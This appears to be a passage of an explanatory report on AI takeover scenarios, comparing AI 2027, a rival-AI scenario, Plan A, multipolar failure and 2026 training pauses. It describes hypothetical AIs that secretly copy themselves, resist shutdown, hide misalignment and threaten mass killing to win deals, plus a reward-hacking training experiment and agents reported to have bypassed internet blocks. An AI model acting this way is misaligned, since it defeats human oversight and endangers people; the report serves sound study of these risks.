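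DeepCent decides to stop running Agent-4 as well, but Agent-4 first secretly copies itself to computers around the world. It then publishes itself online and offers to help governments that fear American dominance. Over a dozen countries start using it, and some put it in charge of weapons. Even so, Agent-4 and Deep-2, as DeepCent now calls its AI, think they have only a 10% chance of taking over, and they expect Elara-3 to overtake them because America has far more chips. They hope that a war between countries will improve their chances. When an Iranian drone attack on an Elaris data centre fails to start one, they propose a deal in which Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets a quarter on behalf of America and its allies, who also keep the Earth.

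Agent-4 and Deep-2 are the weaker side, but they get three-quarters of the universe because they are more willing to gamble and can threaten mass killing. Elara-3 is easier to threaten because it cares about people and wants to prevent the killing, which the other two don't mind.

Rivalry among people also helps Agent-4. Readers of Grace's summary discussed a historical parallel, the conquest of the Aztec empire by a few hundred Spaniards. One pointed out that the empire's local enemies joined the Spaniards in large numbers. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them.

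*AI 2027* has a similar deal between the American and Chinese AIs in both of its endings.

| Story | AIs that make the deal | Which are aligned? | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | American and Chinese | Neither | They lose control, and almost all of them die |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | American and Chinese | American | They keep control |
| Veld's scenario | Elara-3, Agent-4 and Deep-2 | Elara-3 | They keep the Earth and a quarter of space |

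The AIs need a way to enforce their deals, because each would otherwise break a deal as soon as it could win alone. In Veld's scenario and the race ending, they jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, and run it on chips that can't run anything else. In all three stories, people do well only if one of the AIs making the deal is aligned.

The three stories are not independent evidence for this, because Lifland and Kokotajlo worked on all of them. Veld says he took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, although he first tried an ending without it and ran into problems. He also changed more than the number of competitors. In his scenario, alignment is slightly easier, the government is more competent, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. He says Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Readers therefore can't tell how much rivalry contributes to the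 better ending. Veld also thinks the deal could plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and he wrote the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to work out.

### Ability, goals and alignment

Calling two AIs rivals doesn't specify whether they are equally able, whether they have different goals, or whether either is aligned with people, and each of these affects a takeover scenario differently.

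Equal ability prevents one AI from simply ignoring the others. It doesn't prevent them from making a deal.

AIs with different goals have something to bargain over and a reason to distrust one another, which gives people a chance to find an ally. Equal ability offers no protection if the AIs share the same goals, as two copies of Agent-4 would. Competing companies might not produce AIs with different goals. In reply to Kokotajlo, the AI researcher Abram Demski pointed out that even hundreds of companies would be training AI with similar methods on similar data.

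Alignment determines whether people benefit from the balance of power. Suppose three companies each have a 30% chance of producing an aligned AI, and their chances are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 66%, but the chance that all three do is only 3%. With a single company, both figures would be 30%. Having more companies therefore raises both the chance that people have a powerful AI on their side and the chance that they have one against them.

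Whether rival AIs make people safer depends on whether attack or defence is easier. Suppose each company has a 30% chance of aligning its AI, independently of the others. If one aligned AI could protect everybody, having three companies instead of one would raise the chance of safety from 30% to 66%. If one misaligned AI could do irreparable damage, having three would lower the chance to 3%. If the companies' methods were so similar that they all succeeded or all failed, the number of companies would make no difference. Buterin thinks defence will have a strong advantage in the long run, at least in computer security. Kokotajlo thinks attack generally beats defence with AI, which is one reason he wants international regulation of AI development.

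The aligned AI also has to be capable enough to affect the outcome. Elara-3 succeeds partly because the American government gives its developer most of OpenBrain's computing power. An aligned AI two years behind might be able to do little more than warn people.

### How people could lose control without a winner

Christiano's essay "What Failure Looks Like" (2019) describes a loss of control in which no single AI takes over. In the first half, AI becomes very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. Reported crimes are easier to measure than actual crimes, and a company's profits are easier to measure than the good it does. AI improves these numbers while the things they stand for get worse, and people find it increasingly hard to understand what is happening or to change it. In the second half, some AIs have learned to seek influence, and they behave well as long as that serves them.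 Then a war, a disaster or a large cyberattack causes some of them to fail. Others respond by turning on people too, and the failures spread faster than anyone can contain them.

The AIs in the second half don't have to agree on a plan. If many of them would each stop cooperating in a crisis, a single crisis could make them all stop at once. Drexler's methods for preventing collusion might not help, because there may be no messages to intercept.

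"What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, relies even less on any AI's intentions. In his main story, companies automate their management one after another because it makes them faster and cheaper. They increasingly trade with other automated companies, until a large part of the economy produces things mainly for itself. Company boards can no longer tell whether their own companies are serving human interests. Eventually the economy uses up resources people need to live, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. If one company withdrew, its competitors would take over its business. Critch therefore thinks it is a mistake to look only for a dangerous AI, since replacing any one AI would leave the process unchanged.

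Kulveit and colleagues extend this to governments and culture in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). They argue that institutions serve people partly out of need, since companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill most of these roles, the pressure to serve people weakens even if nobody intends it to. Part of this problem already exists in countries that live on oil money, where the government doesn't depend on taxing its citizens and so has less reason to listen to them. The effects could also reinforce one another. As people lose economic importance, they have less influence over the government, which then has less reason to protect their economic position.

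An aligned AI would probably warn its owner before things went that far, but if only one company acts on the warning, it will lose business to companies that don't. Governments face the same choice. Lifland told AXRP that in the race ending, a country that refuses to put AI in charge of its industry expects another country to do so and defeat it. The warning would help more if all the AIs gave it and their owners could agree to slow down together.

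Rivals of equal ability therefore bring risks as well as benefits, even when every AI does what its owner wants. A company with a two-year lead would have time for people to check each important decision. If five companies are a month apart, a company whose managers take a week to approve what a competitor's AI approves in a minute will soon be under pressure to stop requiring their approval.

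## What changes if safety measures come first

Bostrom's forecast of a takeover depends on the AI having no rivals and on people having taken no effective safety measures in advance. They could decline to build the AI, train it to have goals they would endorse, catch it while it is still preparing, or make the rest of the world harder to attack.

| Measure | What it would interrupt | What it requires |
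|---|---|---|
| Not building superintelligence | The whole story | Every country that could build it has to hold back |
| Alignment | The AI's decision to act against people | A training method that still works on an AI cleverer than its makers |
| Detecting misbehaviour | The AI's secret preparations | Signs that the AI can't hide, and people willing to act on them |
| Hardening the outside world | The attack itself | Defences on every route the AI might find |

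Alignment makes an AI less likely to attempt a takeover, while detection and hardening make an attempt less likely to succeed. If an AI has a 40% chance of trying and a 50% chance of succeeding if it tries, the chance of takeover is 20%, and halving either number reduces it to 10%. But people who write about superintelligence often assume that an attempt would succeed whatever the defences. If they are right, little would help except aligning the AI or not building it.

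*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty against building superintelligence until somebody can do so safely. The paper acknowledges that the world would give up some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets, but it still favors the treaty over a race.

Monitoring inside AI companies can protect against a dangerous model only if the model does not detect that it is being tested and managers act on the results.

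### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, managers get a warning about signs of sabotage by Agent-4. An OpenBrain employee quits and leaks a memo about these signs to the *New York Times*, and the committee then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to work together. It learns that Agent-4 is misaligned, shuts it down and starts again with a more transparent design. The first new model, Safer-1, is also misaligned, but people can control it because it reasons in ordinary English that they can read. OpenBrain uses this ability to detect misalignment to gain time to work on alignment. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* quotes the plan, in which AIs still do all of the coding and most of the thinking because hundreds of top researchers would need many years to do it alone.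 People read the results and argue about whether each step is safe.

The rest of the story changes little. China is still close behind, its AI is still misaligned, and the American and Chinese AIs still make a deal. People keep control because the American AI is now aligned, so the good ending depends on OpenBrain solving alignment in a few months.

Eli Lifland told AXRP that all the authors would agree that OpenBrain couldn't be very confident of this. It had too little time to test its improvements, and the intelligence explosion was still uncomfortably fast. The team had failed to write a realistic ending that relied less on luck. They included this one anyway, partly to show what success might look like and partly because publishing only a bad ending would have made them seem more certain of disaster than they were.

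People are also lucky that Agent-4 doesn't resist when OpenBrain locks its memory. When readers asked why it didn't, one answer from the team was that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but much worse at office politics, and that the committee could have made its decision out of Agent-4's sight. The AI Futures Project later said Agent-4 could plausibly resist, which is why it escapes in Steven Veld's scenario. A vote to slow down therefore gives people a chance of keeping control, but the story doesn't show that the chance is good.

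### AI 2040: Plan A

The team's next big scenario, which six authors published in July 2026, was meant to depend less on luck. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's announcement, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the plan's first steps. Each country declares what computing power it has. The world then temporarily stops training new models, probably with a system for inspectors to confirm that data centres are only running existing ones. Development later resumes slowly, in several companies and countries. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* compares the plan to arms control, since each side can take its time only if it knows that the other isn't cutting corners.

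Daniel Kokotajlo explained the plan's four principles in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The first is to buy time by banning runaway intelligence explosions. The second is to make AI research public. Companies would publish how they train their models, including what values they are trying to give them, but customers' conversations would stay private. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wants openness about "everything but the model weights". Outsiders could then spot unsafe work, or an owner who was secretly training AIs to be loyal to him.

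The third principle is to spread AI widely instead of leaving it with a few companies. Kokotajlo thinks this would mostly follow from the first two, because slower and more open research is easier to copy.

The fourth is that the countries should be able to undo the build-up of computing power. Chips would keep accumulating during the slowdown. If the deal collapsed after computing power had grown tenfold or a hundredfold, the new race would be faster than the one the deal had prevented. Kokotajlo therefore wants countries to destroy the data centres built since the deal began if the deal breaks down. This looks like one of the hardest parts of the plan to enforce, because each government would have to destroy some of its most valuable machines just when it had stopped trusting the other.

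In the mid-2030s, development pauses again when AIs are better than top human experts but not yet superintelligent. Those AIs then help to solve alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve it alone even in a decade, but he thinks a billion expert-level AIs thinking a hundred times as fast as people might do it in a few years, provided they are aligned and honest. The plan therefore needs a partial solution to alignment before the AIs' help can be trusted. Critics have noticed that, according to a footnote in the scenario, AIs of this period would steer the world toward a different future if they could.

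He gives several reasons why the few months in the slowdown ending wouldn't be enough. An AI that understands its situation might hide its misalignment until it is too late, so developers can't simply test for it and fix it. They might have to abandon training runs and start over several times on the way to superintelligence. Safety measures might also take time themselves, just as seat belts add to the price of a car.

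Even with the slowdown, most people would experience the fastest change in history. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, after which countries limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a "citizens' dividend" supports the rest.

Plan A depends on governments being able to check one another. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it estimates that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in data centres large enough to declare. The first inspection equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Plan A allows for the possibility of a secret project on smuggled chips, but doesn't expect it to keep up with open projects.

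This is also part of their case against a complete and permanent pause, which they call Plan S. A secret project with 100,000 chips would be far behind everybody else under Plan A, but under Plan S it might be the most advanced in the world. They also expect a permanent pause to collapse eventually, perhaps at a worse moment.

The authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if that happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. The chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe is therefore between about 4% (0.05 × 0.85) and 17% (0.20 × 0.85). Asked for his overall view, Kokotajlo said people would not solve these problems in time.

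Most criticism of the plan has been about politics. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten called it a wish-list that assumes the United States makes only good decisions. Another, in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that anything so strange could persuade politicians. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. His answer is reasonable, because a low chance of adoption would refute the plan only if it were a prediction rather than a recommendation.

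A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a more damaging objection, asking why the government wouldn't simply take over the AI companies if voters and politicians feared them enough to want this deal. The government has legal powers that might allow it, and nationalising the companies would be easier to explain in an election. The political will needed to adopt the plan might therefore also lead governments to nationalise the companies. A few nationalised projects would work against the plan's third principle, even if the pause itself held.

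Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because China's progress depends so much on America's. One rule he suggests would make companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published its own tentative proposals for domestic regulation.

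### Whether a harder target would help

Plan A calls for more time before superintelligence exists. Governments could use that time to make the world harder to attack, for example by requiring laboratories that make DNA to check their orders for dangerous sequences. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, on the website for their book, that such defenses would almost surely fail against a superintelligence.

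Yudkowsky and Soares ask how the AI would respond to safety measures. If American laboratories refused an order, it could look for one abroad that would fill it for enough money. If laboratories only checked orders against a list of known viruses, it could design a new one. Weak AIs could improve computer security by fixing many superficial bugs, but an AI able to secure the whole internet against a superintelligence would probably be dangerous itself. And if people somehow secured both the laboratories and the internet, the AI could found a religion, have robots build a secret laboratory, or do something nobody has thought of. They conclude that the realistic time to stop a rogue superintelligence is before anyone creates it.

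Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take nearly the opposite view of policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, and want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to cope with whatever goes wrong. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For example, restricting advanced AI to a few organizations would increase the power of the largest companies.

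Phishing illustrates where defences should go. Criminals send emails that trick people into giving up passwords, and an AI asked to write such an email often can't tell that it is for a fraud. An AI that refused everything suspicious would be useless for honest work. It makes more sense to filter incoming mail, warn people about fake websites and train staff.

Both sides could be right about different AIs. In an invented example, there are ten independent routes by which an AI could do catastrophic harm, and a hardening programme completely closes eight of them.

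| Chance that the AI succeeds on any one open route | Chance of catastrophe before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 10% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 75% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 99% |

If the AI tries every route, the same programme prevents three-quarters of the danger from the weakest AI and almost none from the strongest. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that a superintelligence would find more than ten routes.

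In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team accepts that control without alignment is valuable while AIs are near human level, but expects it to fail later. The team borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everybody else. A good password will stop everyone except Mossad. The team thinks people will have to worry about whether AIs are loyal, as a government that fears foreign spies has to worry about its own staff. Using AIs for defence doesn't solve this if they are misaligned too.

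Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will ever be so far ahead. They argue that in many areas people already perform close to the limit because the outcomes are partly random, and they predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting elections. The AI Futures Project agrees that there must be a limit but sees no reason for it to be at the human level. Human forecasting improved after researchers identified unusually good forecasters and learned how to combine their answers, so people hadn't reached the limit in 1980, though this doesn't show how much room remains.

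In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two teams jointly list eleven points of agreement. They think that alignment is unsolved and that nobody should rely on it as the only defence. They would not give current AIs control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough technical staff to understand the industry. They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

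Their statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans. The *AI 2027* team accepts that AI will be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if it arrives within a decade, their view has failed or is no longer useful. They don't expect it that soon, because they think an AI would have to learn from the real world, which takes time. The two sides would give similar advice about the same AI, so they disagree about policy mainly because they expect AIs with different abilities.

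All of them also wrote that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* team's forecasts of November 2026 were much earlier, so at least some of its members probably no longer hold that view.

A government can act before settling whether takeover scenarios are predictions or illustrations. DNA screening and better security would help against criminals using today's AI and against agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face. It would be a mistake to treat these measures as protection against Agent-5. Even if they stopped today's agents, that would be little evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong.

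### Scenario scrutiny

Yudkowsky and Soares test a policy by imagining what happens next when they ask where else the AI could order its DNA. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the *AI 2027* team at the AI Futures Project recommends doing this systematically. The team asks anyone with a policy for advanced AI to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. If nobody can write one, that is a bad sign for the policy.

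Retraining workers is one of the team's examples. In the past, people whose jobs disappeared found new ones, so retraining sounds sensible. But in a story where AI can do all office work, the writer has to say what the workers retrain for. If the answer is manual work, the writer then has to ask how long AI researchers would take to build good robots.

A law making AI companies pay for the harm they cause has a different problem. If Congress passed one in 2026 and events then followed *AI 2027*, the threat of a lawsuit would hardly matter when OpenBrain had to decide whether to shut down Agent-4 with a Chinese rival two months behind. A supporter could reply that the law was meant to prevent misuse by criminals and might work well in a story about that. The team accepts this reply but suggests asking how far the writer had to bend the story to make the policy matter.

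Writers should also check whether everyone in the story is following their incentives. Two countries that would otherwise be racing will look for ways to cheat on a treaty, so a story in which neither tries needs an explanation. One reader objected that real leaders often act out of pride or on impulse, which is a good reason to try several versions, including some in which a leader behaves foolishly.

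The method changed the team's own plans. The team wanted its new scenario to have the United States and China agree to a pause before AI could replace human coders, but then realised that much of the technology for verifying such an agreement didn't exist. It went back and added a crash programme to develop that technology, and moved verification up its list of real priorities.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, since the author chooses the events. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. The builder shouldn't get the contract without one, but having one isn't enough. The team also warns that writers can become too attached to one story. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) describes the same danger in military and intelligence planning, where people tend to stick to their first estimate of a risk, especially if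 they plan from a single scenario.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) leaves British policy responses out of its scenarios so that officials can test their own policies against them. Reading the scenarios as predictions would mean assuming that the government does nothing in response.

### Warnings that change what they predict

Publishing a scenario can change what happens. Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's website. If officials act on such a warning and nothing terrible happens, the warning may look like a failed prediction.

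Suppose a team publishes a takeover scenario and puts the chance of takeover at 40% if nobody acts, and governments then take measures that cut it to 10%. A sceptic thought the chance was 10% even without those measures. Both should now think a takeover is unlikely, so its absence can't show who was right, but evidence about the AIs could. If inspectors kept finding models that tried to gain power and failed only because of the new safeguards, that would support the team. If the models never tried, even when they had every opportunity and no sign that they were being tested, that would support the sceptic.

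Authors could use the same argument to excuse almost any failed forecast, because someone will have taken a precaution. They can guard against this by saying in advance which measures would be enough to change their forecast.

A warning could also make its own prediction come true. A story about a race with China might convince officials that they have to race. The AI Futures Project wrote in a footnote to *AI 2027* that it had "no desire to hype AI", but readers can draw conclusions the group didn't intend.

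Language models learn by predicting text, and much of the text about superintelligence describes it killing everyone. Some people worry that a future AI might treat this as how a superintelligence is supposed to behave.

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes the clearest evidence for this. Anthropic researchers wrote two sets of fake documents about Claude, the company's AI. One set described Claude as well-behaved, and the other described it as constantly "reward hacking", or getting high scores by cheating instead of doing the task. The researchers trained a copy of Claude on each set and gave both copies a hard task on which cheating was tempting. The copy trained on the documents about cheating cheated more.

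The project has two main reasons for not worrying much. First, the researchers trained the model on these documents in a separate, concentrated step, which affects it more than a few stories among trillions of words would. Second, most of the effect disappeared when they then trained the model to behave well, even by fairly simple methods. A slight increase remained in one version of the test, and the researchers didn't explain it.

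The team adds that its story is a tiny part of what an AI reads, and that companies could leave such stories out of the training data if they turned out to matter. They could also add stories about AIs that behave well. One reader objected that training can cover only some situations, and that in an unfamiliar one, such as taking over the world, an AI might fall back on characters it had read about. The experiment can't rule this out, because it tested cheating on a task, not behaviour in unfamiliar situations. But asking scenario writers to stay silent would be a poor solution, since thousands of stories about murderous robots are already online.

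### The pauses of 2026

Kraus complained that hardly anyone in the Sable story reacts to AI before it is too late. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after their agents went beyond the limits set for them.

| When | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
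| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, which also halted outside cybersecurity tests, described its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). OpenAI paused training in September after an agent in training got around a block on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI also shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that hadn't reliably stayed within its permitted limits in tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests,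 WSJ reports* (September 2026).

In this case, two leading companies gave up training time in the middle of a race without waiting for a law, so a scenario in which AI companies ignore every warning needs revising. *AI 2027* needs less revision than the Sable story, because its characters argue about stopping and could have voted either way.

But the pauses were small compared with what the scenarios' authors think is necessary. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 8% in two weeks, so even a total halt of that length would have set OpenAI back very little. OpenAI's halt in August was only partial, and the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after its largest training run could go ahead. The slowdown ending requires a few months, and Kokotajlo thinks even that would probably be too short.

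Competition helps explain why a company acting alone might stop so briefly. A company two months ahead loses a quarter of its lead in a two-week halt. For this reason, Plan A has the governments stop everyone at once.

The companies also paused because they had caught their agents doing something wrong. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 takes care to give OpenBrain no such proof. The events of 2026 are good evidence that companies will react to a clumsy AI, but much weaker evidence of how they would react to a careful one. A careful AI might give them only ambiguous signs, like those that divide the committee in the scenario.

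A writer revising one of these scenarios could add short pauses after visible accidents and calculate the total delay. Four accidents a year, each followed by a two-week halt, would stop work for about 15% of the year. A takeoff that would otherwise take twelve months would take about fourteen. The extra two months might matter a great deal if people used them to investigate their AIs' goals, but hardly at all if they only fixed the vulnerability that the last agent had exploited.
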